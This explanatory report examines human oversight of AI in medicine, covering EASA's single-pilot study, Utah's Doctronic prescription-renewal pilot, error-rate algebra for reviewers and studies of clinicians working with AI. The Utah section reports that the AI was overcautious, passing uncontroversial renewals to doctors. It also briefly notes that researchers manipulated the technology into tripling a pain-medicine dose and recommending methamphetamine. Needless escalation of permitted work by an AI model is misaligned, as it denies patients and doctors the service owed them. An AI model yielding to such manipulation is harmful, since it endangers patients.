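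Two pilots cost more than one, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has studied whether large airliners could fly with only one at the controls. One proposal (eMCOs) would keep two pilots at the controls for take-off and landing but let one rest during the cruise. A more radical proposal (SiPOs) would have a single pilot for the whole flight. The resulting risk assessment is *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025).

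The research did not support either change. AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) quotes the conclusion that, with current cockpits, one-pilot flights offering the same level of safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". According to AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025), today's technology could not adequately reduce four risks:

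- the only pilot at the controls becomes seriously ill;
- the pilot is too tired to fly well;
- the pilot becomes drowsy;
- nobody is there to catch the pilot's mistakes.

A resting colleague is only a partial solution, because someone who has just woken up may be too groggy to take over at once. Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025) examined this grogginess, known as *sleep inertia*, in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia”*, along with pilots' fatigue and boredom. A doctor on call for an AI system could have the same difficulty if woken by an alarm.

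The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, doubts that anyone could ever make these risks tolerable, and argues that automation can't replace the second pilot without making flights less safe. Its members have jobs to protect, and its claim is stronger than the EASA study's finding that one pilot has not been shown to be as safe as two, which does not prove that one pilot is dangerous. AIN reports that EASA wants more research and new cockpit technology before it recommends a change.

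EASA has in effect required anyone who wants to remove a supervisor to show first that flights will stay as safe. Regulators must decide whether to require similar proof when a company wants to withdraw doctors' review of its medical AI in stages. The Swedish trial met a comparable demand by measuring what happened to women whose scans had only one reader. Its standard was looser, though, because the researchers would accept the new method even if it could have led to somewhat more interval cancers.

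In all four arrangements, at least one expert takes part in every case. They differ mainly in whether the expert or the machine judges first, and in how much of the expert's time they save.

| Arrangement | Who judges first | What the expert sees | Share of cases an expert examines | Cost in expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release (supervised AMIE) | The AI | The conversation, the AI's note and its draft message | All | About 40% less than a full text consultation |
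| Sorting by risk (Swedish mammography trial) | The AI, by scoring the scan | The scan and its score, with marks on higher-scoring scans | All, with a second radiologist for the highest scores | 44% fewer readings |
| AI as a check (AI Consult) | The clinician | The patient, then any alerts | All | The whole visit, plus time for alerts |
| Continuous command (two-pilot cockpit) | The pilots | The instruments and each other's actions | All, throughout the flight | Two pilots for the whole flight |

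## What happened when Utah planned to phase out doctors' review of AI prescription renewals?

Utah is the first US state to let an AI system legally take part in renewing prescriptions. In January 2026, the state announced a pilot in which a system from the company Doctronic helps renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. Under the plan, doctors approve every renewal in the first phase, later check renewals that the AI has already sent, and eventually check only a sample. By autumn, the AI had completed only a few hundred renewals, the state had made it harder to move past the first phase, and Utah's medical licensing board had asked the state to suspend the pilot.

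### How the state made it legal

Normally only a licensed professional may authorise a renewal. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs a *regulatory sandbox*, in which the state temporarily waives particular rules for one company and studies what happens. The profession's regulator has to agree. The office's *Draft Agreement* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025 despite its title, gave Doctronic 12 months in the sandbox. The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) reports that renewals began in December 2025.

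The main argument for the pilot is that it would improve access to medication. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), the state says renewals make up roughly 80% of all medication activity and hopes that faster ones will stop people from running out of medicine. Doctronic's proposal adds that all but five Utah counties have too few primary care doctors in at least part of the county. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. However, people also skip medicines because of side effects, cost or forgetfulness, and faster renewals won't help much with those.

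### From request to pharmacy

Suppose a man with type 2 diabetes is running out of metformin, a common drug for it. His request goes through these steps:

1. He opens an account, and an outside service verifies his identity.
2. He photographs the label on his pill bottle. The AI reads the drug and dose and checks that the name is his.
3. The system looks him up in Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a doctor.
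4. The AI asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and any blood tests he was due to have.
5. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, the AI approves 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. The pharmacist can see that an AI made the decision and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor.

The AI must also escalate a case if the information conflicts, the case is too complex, or the drug may be causing a complication. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point and must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals. The service costs $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

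The agreement lists 192 drugs in nine groups, ranging from vitamins and ibuprofen to antidepressants and blood thinners. The state has since removed two, flecainide (for irregular heartbeat) and a headache medicine containing butalbital. The list excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and, at least in principle, drugs that need routine blood tests. The AI is not allowed to start a patient on a new drug or change a dose.

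### Two hundred and fifty of what?

In Phase 1, a doctor reviews the AI's renewals before they go to the pharmacy. From Phase 2 onwards, the AI decides on its own, because the prescription goes to the pharmacy before any doctor has looked at it.

| Phase | What doctors review | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy | Originally 250 patients in total; now 250 prescriptions in each drug group |
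| 2 | Every renewal, after the AI has sent it | The next 1,000 patients |
| 3 | 5–10% of renewals each month | The rest of the pilot |

Published accounts disagree about how to count the 250 cases that doctors must review. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes a review of the first 250 patients, while JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes 250 renewals for each class of drug. The original agreement counted 250 patients across the whole system, but the state later amended it to require 250 filled prescriptions for each drug group, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Deseret News (2026) had reported the stricter rule by April.

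Before this amendment, the AI could have renewed 250 prescriptions for blood pressure tablets and then started sending out blood thinners by itself, even if no doctor had ever reviewed its blood thinner renewals. The nine groups now require 2,250 prescriptions in total, and the office still has to approve the move to Phase 2. The office has announced no change to the 1,000 patients in Phase 2, though if groups advance separately, it presumably has to count those patients separately too.

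The 5–10% sample in Phase 3 comes from the original agreement, while the 10% minimum that the state also mentions belongs to a later pilot. Checking such a sample over many months can measure how often the AI makes mistakes, but it protects few individual patients. Suppose the AI renews 1,000 prescriptions in a month and 10 of them are unsafe. A random 5% sample would miss all ten about 60% of the time, and a 10% sample about 35% of the time. Neither Phase 2 nor Phase 3 would count as review under the office's own draft law of November 2026.

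### What the data show

The pilot has been small. From January to September 2026, patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600, about a quarter. Nonalgorithmic summarises these figures from data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the public radio station KUER published on 22 October.

In May 2026, the state still described the pilot as being in Phase 1. If only renewals the AI completed count towards the 250, at most two of the nine drug groups could have reached that number by the end of September. Under the original rule, the whole system could have left Phase 1 by then.

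The system's caution probably explains part of the low completion rate. Zach Boyd, who directs the AI office, said the system was overly cautious and often passed uncontroversial decisions to doctors, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The slides in State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* call this overcaution good. It is certainly safer than too little caution, but every unnecessary escalation takes up time that the pilot is supposed to save doctors.

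Doctronic's figure for the first five months is higher, with the AI recommending renewal in 72% of cases, but the two figures are probably calculated from different totals. The 2,317 requests might include some that never reached a recommendation, such as those for a drug that isn't on the list or from someone who gave up at the identity check.

In those five months, the first doctor to review a case agreed with the AI 91% of the time, and at least one of two doctors agreed with it 97% of the time. Out of every 100 cases, the first doctor disagreed with the AI in about 9, and the second doctor sided with the AI in about 6 of those. The company quotes the 97% in public, which is more flattering because only one of the two doctors has to agree. But the 91% may understate how well the AI did, since doctors also disagree with each other. According to the state's slides, doctors agree with the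 AI as often as they agree with each other.

The data KUER published include 13 renewals that raised safety concerns and that both doctors disputed. If the AI completed these renewals, they make up at least 2% of all the renewals it completed. In Phase 1, a doctor can stop such a renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. At the same rate in Phase 2, about 20 of the next 1,000 patients could receive their tablets before a doctor objected.

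A disputed renewal isn't necessarily harmful. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months into the pilot, rates the worst disagreements as "minor-to-moderate" risk, but those ratings came from Doctronic's own analyses. Nonalgorithmic reports that the state was only beginning to check the company's figures in the autumn, with ten volunteer clinicians and no official auditor.

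### What an agreement rate can't prove

The 91% agreement rate is somewhat reassuring, because doctors would probably disagree with the AI often if it made gross mistakes. But most renewals are fine, so high agreement is easy to achieve. If 97 of 100 requests are safe to renew, a program that approves all 100 without reading them will agree with a perfect doctor 97% of the time, yet get all three unsafe requests wrong. Doctronic's AI is clearly more careful than that, since it doesn't recommend every renewal. Even so, it could make dangerous mistakes and still have a high overall rate. Utah's agreement with Doctronic requires separate rates for the requests the AI accepts and those it refuses, which would be more informative.

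Agreement between the AI and the doctor also doesn't show that the doctor was right. The reviewers work with Doctronic and check decisions the AI has already made. If a patient's kidneys are failing and neither the AI nor the doctor has that information, both may approve a renewal that will harm him.

The company reports no adverse events so far, but that result reflects the AI and its doctors working together, so it can't show what would have happened without the doctors. The numbers are also small. Even if doctors found no serious errors in a group's first 250 prescriptions, the true rate of such errors could plausibly be as high as 1.2%.

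According to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026), the state had earlier given an even higher figure, saying that the AI's recommendations matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases. This figure may come from a study in Doctronic's proposal, in which the AI's treatment plans matched clinicians' in 99.2% of 500 online urgent care visits. Two of the company's founders co-wrote the study, and planning urgent care treatment is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for another three months.

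None of these figures covers people who try to mislead the system. Axios also reports that security researchers got the technology behind the service to triple a patient's dose of a pain medicine and to recommend methamphetamine as a treatment. The state's review concluded that the pilot's safeguards greatly limit the danger to typical users and block controlled substances. That seems to answer the concern about methamphetamine, but it is less convincing for patients who hide a symptom to keep their prescription.

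### The medical board asks for a halt

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), whose job is to protect patients, learned of the agreement only after the system was live. On 20 April it recommended the pilot's immediate suspension. The board argued that every renewal calls for a clinical decision, because the dose may need adjusting or a new drug may interact with the old one. It also argued that patients who keep renewing without an assessment can stay on outdated treatment for years. Its chair, Alan Smith, had told a meeting in March that he feared nothing would happen "until we have some deaths", according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program*.

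The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the AI office and the licensing division replied that a doctor was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They added that medical professionals had vetted it before launch. Eleven of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, but the board only advises the department and couldn't force it to stop the pilot.

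The state's reply is a good answer to the claim that patients were in danger in April, but a weaker one to the board's main point that renewals need a clinician's judgement, because the state was relying on doctors' review and plans to phase it out.

In its May memorandum, the office made the better argument that ordinary renewals are often less careful than the board implied. A doctor covering for a colleague may work through a queue of requests without looking closely at recent blood tests, and Utah's pharmacists can already give emergency refills of many drugs without the prescriber's approval. A system that asks every patient about side effects could improve on these practices. The office conceded that the comparison is imperfect, since a pharmacist talks to the patient face to face and may remember their history.

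Relations seem to have improved since. The board has set up a working group on AI that meets regularly with the office and comments on new proposals.

### The blood tests that the AI may not see

The man with diabetes might collect his metformin on time every month while his kidneys slowly fail. Surescripts would show regular refills. A blood test would show that a doctor should reconsider the drug, but the result would be in his health record, which the AI may not have access to. The AI can ask whether he has had his tests, but he may not know the results or what they mean.

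Researchers from MIT, Stanford and other institutions point out in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that public documents don't show that the AI system has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes. According to Nonalgorithmic, they conclude that rules can't escalate a case based on data the system doesn't have.

The state's main defence is that the list excludes drugs that need routine blood tests. But Nonalgorithmic names two drugs on the list that need blood tests for safe use, levothyroxine (for an underactive thyroid) and sacubitril-valsartan (for heart failure). The office's own memorandum gives metformin, which is also on the list, as an example of a drug for which kidney tests are relevant.

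The office accepted that health records matter most in this kind of care, where a long-term illness changes between visits. It considered requiring patients to either give access to their records or have a free video appointment, but decided that Doctronic should only have to recommend one or the other. Patients can decline both if they give a reason. A strict rule would shut out people whose records the system can't retrieve and who don't want an appointment, and by one estimate 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. These are the people the pilot could help most.

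This compromise is reasonable for allergy tablets but harder to defend for metformin, particularly because part of the office's reasoning was that doctors review every renewal in Phase 1. That reason will no longer apply once a drug group reaches Phase 2.

The office did propose strict conditions for some riskier drugs. Before each renewal of certain blood thinners, the AI would have to ask about signs of bleeding, recent or planned procedures and new painkillers, and the case would go to a doctor if the patient reported any of these. The patient would also need current blood test results on file and a doctor's visit after about 90 days. These conditions address Smith's worry, reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that blood thinners become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

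### Whose name is on the prescription?

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says a practitioner is accountable for every renewal because each one carries a licensed doctor's name. But under the agreement, the licensing division promises not to enforce several rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a doctor who is only the named prescriber for the AI's renewals and has no direct contact with the patient. Such a doctor would probably not lose their licence over a bad renewal, which removes one of the main ways of holding doctors accountable.

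Patients can still sue, and Doctronic has malpractice insurance. But in the spring, its terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In May, the office proposed that Doctronic delete the first clause and stop applying the cap to renewals. The office now says that companies in the sandbox may not broadly disclaim liability. Yet the *JAMA Internal Medicine* article, published at the end of August, still describes terms that cap damages, deny any doctor-patient relationship and require individual arbitration. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't worked out who is responsible, mostly because no one has brought the question to them.

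### The FDA stands aside

State and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). But Utah waived its own requirements, and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

Daniel Aaron, a law professor at the University of Utah who also has a medical degree, told KUER that the system meets the federal definition of a medical device. This is plausible, because the exemption for software that a doctor can check is unlikely to cover an AI that acts before a doctor reviews its decision. Utah's AI office replies that its agreements waive only state rules and leave the FDA's authority intact. That is correct, but this authority doesn't help patients if the FDA chooses not to use it.

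Doctronic is collecting much of its evidence from customers, whereas the makers of the automated eye test ran a trial first. Aaron doubts that the data will be good enough to determine whether the system is safe, and wants the state to suspend the pilot and redesign it. Bressman (2026) calls the state's approach a "flawed regulatory playbook" in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*.

### From renewals to first prescriptions

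The state has meanwhile approved more pilots, some of which go beyond renewals:

- Legion Health renews psychiatric drugs, but not antipsychotics or benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives). The AI must hand over to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy.
- August AI renews existing prescriptions, as Doctronic does.
- Nolla Health diagnoses mild acne in adults and prescribes treatments for the skin. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) describes this as the first state-regulated path for AI to issue an initial prescription.
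- Expect Fitness assesses patients and gives them physical therapy exercises. Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, mentions physical therapy after childbirth among the new uses.

Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that two large local health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on to the experiment.

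The newer agreements are stricter in some ways. Doctronic's agreement uses how often doctors agree with its AI as a benchmark but sets no minimum rate. Legion needs doctors to agree with its AI in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's 91% would fall well short of those thresholds, and its 97% would also fall short. At Nolla, two independent doctors must approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. The company can apply to relax this requirement only after hundreds of cases with at least 95% agreement, and only if the AI has never missed a reason to stop. After a severe adverse event, the system must return to full review.

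Mello warned in June about "scope creep", in which approval for one use of AI leads quickly to others. By October Utah had gone from renewals to diagnosis, and its slides for the medical board mention about 40 further proposals. However, a new use isn't always more dangerous. A patient can stop using an acne cream that irritates the skin, while a wrongly renewed blood thinner can cause a fatal bleed.

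Doctronic's 12-month term ended in October 2026, and the agreement allows an extension only if the office grants one. In mid-November, Nonalgorithmic still described the service as available and reported that the company plans to expand to other states.

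## Do expert supervisors catch the AI's mistakes?

Expert supervisors catch some of the AI's mistakes but miss many. They also sometimes overrule the AI when it is right, so review can add errors as well as remove them. Utah's plan to withdraw doctors' review in stages assumes that the review eventually stops being worthwhile. Simple algebra shows when it might even start to do harm.

### When review removes more errors than it adds

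Suppose the program that diagnoses rashes also examines moles and decides which ones need a biopsy, in which a doctor removes tissue to test it for cancer. A dermatologist reviews every decision. Three numbers determine how many decisions are wrong in the end:

- *e* is the share of the AI's decisions that are wrong;
- *d* is the share of those wrong decisions that the dermatologist corrects;
- *f* is the share of the AI's correct decisions that the dermatologist wrongly overturns.

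The AI errors that survive the review make up *e*(1 − *d*) of all decisions, and the errors that the dermatologist introduces make up (1 − *e*)*f*. The final error rate is the sum of the two:

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Without review, the error rate would be *e*. Review helps only if it removes more errors (*e* × *d*) than it adds ((1 − *e*) × *f*). This means more than half of the dermatologist's overrides must be right.

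Say the dermatologist corrects 60% of the AI's errors and overturns 2% of its correct decisions. For 1,000 moles, the results depend on how good the program is:

| | Program wrong in 10% of cases | Program wrong in 2% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's errors | 100 | 20 |
| Errors the dermatologist corrects | 60 | 12 |
| Errors the dermatologist adds | 18 | about 20 |
| Errors after review | 58 | about 28 |

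Review cuts the first program's error rate from 10% to 5.8%, but raises the second program's from 2% to about 2.8%. The dermatologist is equally skilled in both cases, but the better program makes fewer errors to correct and leaves more correct decisions to spoil. Review leaves the error rate unchanged when *e* = *f* ÷ (*d* + *f*), which here is 0.02 ÷ 0.62, or about 3.2%.

*d* and *f* probably vary from program to program. A dermatologist who rarely sees a program fail may check its decisions less carefully and correct fewer errors, but may also overturn fewer correct decisions. Only the ratio of *f* to *d* affects the break-even point. A dermatologist who overturned decisions at random would have equal *d* and *f*, and would improve a program only if it was wrong more than half the time.

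A count of errors also gives them all equal weight, even though some do more harm than others. Suppose the 12 errors the dermatologist corrects in the better program are missed melanomas, and the 20 or so new errors are unnecessary biopsies. Review then increases the number of errors but is clearly worth having, because a missed melanoma can kill and a biopsy leaves a small scar. If the dermatologist instead tends to dismiss correct warnings of melanoma, even the review that cuts errors from 10% to 5.8% could do more harm than good. A hospital can account for this by multiplying each side of the comparison by the harm each kind of error does.

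Review also costs money. According to *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), it is worthwhile when the AI's chance of error exceeds the error rate after review by more than the cost of the review divided by the cost of an error. Suppose reviewers leave 1% of entries wrong and each check costs $2. If an error costs $100, a check pays for itself when the AI's chance of error exceeds 3%. If an error costs $10,000, the threshold falls to just over 1%, so it makes little sense to use a single cut-off for every kind of decision.

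Anyone who wants to stop reviewing must also know that the AI's error rate is low enough. According to a rule of thumb in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), finding no errors in about 3 ÷ *q* cases shows that the rate is below *q*. For the break-even point of 3.2%, that is about 93 moles. The hospital would have to compare the program's decisions with something more reliable than the dermatologist's opinion, such as laboratory results.

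### Listening to hearts with a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested what doctors do when an AI system gradually fails. They asked 48 physicians and medical students to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI, and told them it had been 96% accurate in testing. Eighteen of the participants were final-year students, and only 11 were experienced physicians.

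Each person heard 40 recordings in four blocks of ten. The researchers chose the AI's recommendations so that nine were right in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the last. In the last block, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

The physicians' accuracy fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. Half of them classified each recording before they saw the AI's recommendation, and the accuracy of these first answers stayed roughly the same throughout. The decline must therefore have come from the AI's bad advice rather than from harder recordings. From the second block onwards, the physicians did better than the AI but worse than they would have done without it.

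In the first block, the AI was right 90% of the time and the physicians 81.5%. However many of the AI's errors they caught, they must have rejected at least 9% of its correct recommendations. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so the physicians' accuracy of 58.3% means that they rejected about 58% of the errors, which gives an estimate of *d*. If they caught the same share in the first block, they also rejected about 16% of the correct recommendations there. The break-even point is then about 22%, so these physicians would improve an AI that is wrong more often than that and make a more accurate one worse. This estimate is rough because *d* may have differed between the blocks.

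Few physicians noticed the AI's decline. After the experiment, six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned it unprompted, and 18 (37.5%) reported it when the researchers asked about changes in the system. Their average trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, although it had just been wrong ten times in a row.

Physicians did no better when they made up their own minds before seeing the AI's answer, which is a common suggestion for experts. The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to judge first. In the last block, this group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. As the AI got worse, the physicians who judged first became less confident in their own answers, even though those answers were as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues suspect that many of these physicians doubted themselves instead of the AI because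 they believed it was 96% accurate.

The experiment had only 24 people in each group, so it is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but it is a good reason not to assume that judging first helps. HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* reproduces the abstract of an analysis of 52 clinical studies, which also found that clinicians benefited more when they looked at the case and the AI's output together than when they judged the case first.

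Unlike the physicians in this experiment, real supervisors can examine the patient and may notice signs such as shortness of breath. They are also unlikely to face an AI system whose accuracy falls from 90% to zero within 40 cases, but a slower decline could be even harder to notice. A busy clinic also adds fatigue and time pressure.

### Are people and AI better together?

A doctor and an AI together may do better than the doctor alone, or better than either alone. A hospital deciding whether to use AI needs to know whether doctors do better with it than without it, but a hospital deciding whether a doctor should review the AI needs to know whether the two together do better than the AI alone.

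*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The combinations outperformed people alone by 0.64, on a scale similar to Cohen's d, but did worse by 0.23 than whichever of the two was better alone.

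The second comparison is demanding, because the researchers identified the better performer after seeing the results, and luck may have raised its score. The average also combines opposite results. When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination beat both, by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54.

Two tasks from a single study illustrate this. The AI was right 73% of the time in both, and the people in the study saw its predictions before they answered:

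| | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI made errors equally often in the two tasks, so the difference in results comes from *d* and *f*. To raise accuracy from 73% to 90% on the bird task, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes. With the hotel reviews, they overturned more correct answers than wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

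Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, models a clinician who follows the AI a fixed share of the time, whether or not it is right. The pair's accuracy then always lies between the AI's and the clinician's. The result for hotel reviews fits this model if people followed the AI about 78% of the time without knowing when it was wrong. The result for birds doesn't fit, because 90% is higher than either accuracy alone. Those people must have been able to tell many of the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

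More recent AI has not changed the overall picture. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, the kind that writes text or produces images. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the results included the AI working alone. AI agents found and read the papers with little human involvement, and the researchers checked only small samples of their work.

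Many participants in these experiments were students or people recruited online. Specialists might supervise AI better, but they can also fail to benefit from a good one. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists by Pranav Rajpurkar's team. The AI read chest X-rays better than 78% of the radiologists by one standard measure, yet their average accuracy was no higher with its help. They gave its output too little weight. Many physicians in the heart-sound experiment made the opposite mistake and followed an AI that was wrong.

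Trials of doctors who use language models have had similarly mixed results. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes one in which OpenAI's GPT-4 did well by itself, but doctors with access to it reasoned no better than doctors with conventional resources. In a later trial, doctors who used a language model handled patient care modestly better. GPT-4 is an old model, and a better one would probably raise the doctors' scores, but doctors would also have to beat a higher standard to be useful as supervisors.

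Some researchers think the experiments understate how well people can supervise AI, because they give people little chance to learn. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined all 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and argues that most left out features that would help people learn when to trust the AI. The criticism is fair, since a radiologist who uses a program for a year may learn its weaknesses. But practice alone may not be enough. In The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, researchers describe their own experiment, in which people still had not learned to disregard poor recommendations after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

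### Why most healthcare studies report a benefit

Reviews of medical AI can give a much more favourable impression. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies from 2015 to 2025 and classed the results of 121 (86%) as positive. Of the 87 studies that directly compared people with and without AI, 76 were positive.

These figures are compatible with Vaccaro and colleagues' results, because most of the studies compared clinicians who had AI with clinicians who didn't. In both analyses, AI usually helped people. Fewer studies can show whether people improve the AI's results, because only 36 of the 67 studies that compared diagnoses with and without AI also reported how the AI did alone.

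The 86% is also the share of studies counted as positive, so it doesn't measure how much anyone gained. A study could count as positive because staff liked the system or worked faster. Strong and colleagues warn against reading the figure as an estimate of effectiveness, and note that few studies followed patients to see whether they fared better. Of the 26 studies on choosing or planning treatment, for instance, four measured results such as deaths, complications or asthma attacks.

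In the review, the benefits of AI were clearest when it did a specific, limited job, such as highlighting part of an image or putting urgent cases first, and clinicians kept the final decision. Resident doctors found more hip fractures on X-rays with AI, and an AI for detecting brain bleeds worked best as a second reader alongside radiologists. When the AI gave frequent false alarms, staff had more to check and their work got worse.

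### Which experts and tasks gain the most?

Less experienced clinicians often gain the most from AI. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, an AI system's list of possible diagnoses helped less experienced doctors recognise rare blood diseases but made no difference to specialists. When the AI's answers were biased, the benefit was much smaller.

The people who gain most from good advice may therefore be worst at rejecting bad advice. Tajima cites an experiment in which 223 doctors and nurses assessed wounds for skin damage from moisture. Correct AI recommendations raised the odds of a correct decision about tenfold, while wrong ones made staff less accurate. Staff with more years of experience were less likely to follow the wrong recommendations. A hospital might give AI to its junior doctors to improve diagnoses, but it would probably want senior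 doctors to supervise an AI that acts by itself.

In a study of 357 patients aged 50 or over who were at risk of heart disease, primary care staff detected 92.3% of significant valve disease with an AI stethoscope and 46.2% with an ordinary one (HealthDay, *AI-enabled stethoscope detects more valvular heart disease cases*, 2026). These percentages match 12 and 6 out of 13 patients, so few of the patients may have had the disease. The task was close to the one in the heart-sound experiment, but the AI was working properly, whereas Schlicker and colleagues tested what happens when it isn't.

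Even a helpful AI does little if doctors don't use it. *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* (Medcalf) describes a large trial in Britain's National Health Service. Offering the stethoscopes to clinics didn't significantly increase the number of heart failure diagnoses, mainly because many doctors didn't use them consistently. Doctors who used them as intended made more diagnoses and made them faster, although these doctors may already have been more careful than the others.

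People and AI have also worked well together on reviewing documents. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for checking requests for default judgments, in which a court rules against someone who hasn't responded to a claim, such as one for an unpaid debt. The reviewer has to confirm, for example, that the person agreed to the debt and that the company suing them owns it. With an assistant that cited the relevant passages, people worked 24–34% faster. A larger share of what they identified was correct, and there was no evidence that they missed more. Citations probably help because a reviewer can check them in seconds, whereas a doctor has no passage to look up when an AI system calls a heart sound abnormal.

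*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a randomised trial in which staff who used AI to search for patients suitable for cancer trials were as accurate as staff who read the records by hand, and took much less time. The Swedish mammography trial, in which radiologists with AI found more cancers with fewer readings, is a more important success because it took place in routine screening. But these studies measured the final result, so they don't show how often reviewers caught the AI's own errors.

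The researchers in The Parliament Magazine cite a study in which child welfare experts corrected an algorithm's wrong advice. A social worker may know things about a family that the algorithm was never given, which is a good reason to expect a high *d*. That reason applies less to radiologists, who often work from the same image as the AI system.

People and AI may also make different mistakes when they have the same information. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Combining human and AI diagnoses gave more accurate results than using either alone, because the errors partly cancelled out. The study suggests that doctors know things that could improve a strong AI, and that much of this knowledge is lost when a doctor only accepts or rejects the AI's answer. It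 doesn't show that doctors are good supervisors, because nobody had the final say in these combinations.

### Do experts lose the skills they need?

A supervisor who catches 60% of the AI's errors today may catch fewer after years of relying on it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancer. AI can mark suspicious growths on the screen during the examination.

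*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. The study compared colonoscopies they performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced it. The share in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The drop is worrying, but the study wasn't randomised, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, or something else may have changed at the centres.

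A newer study from Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers recorded how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
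|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. Their rate afterward, 36.3%, was no better than their starting rate after adjusting for differences between patients, so they seem to have neither learned from the AI nor lost skill. The experienced doctors' rate didn't change significantly at any stage.

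The two studies conflict less than they seem. The margin of error for the experienced doctors in Norway includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, too few to say much about them individually. Neither study followed doctors for the five or ten years over which skills might fade.

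*Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that AI helps doctors find more adenomas but also leads them to remove 39% more hyperplastic polyps, which may bring extra costs and worry without preventing cancer. A doctor who supervised the AI well would remove fewer of these polyps.

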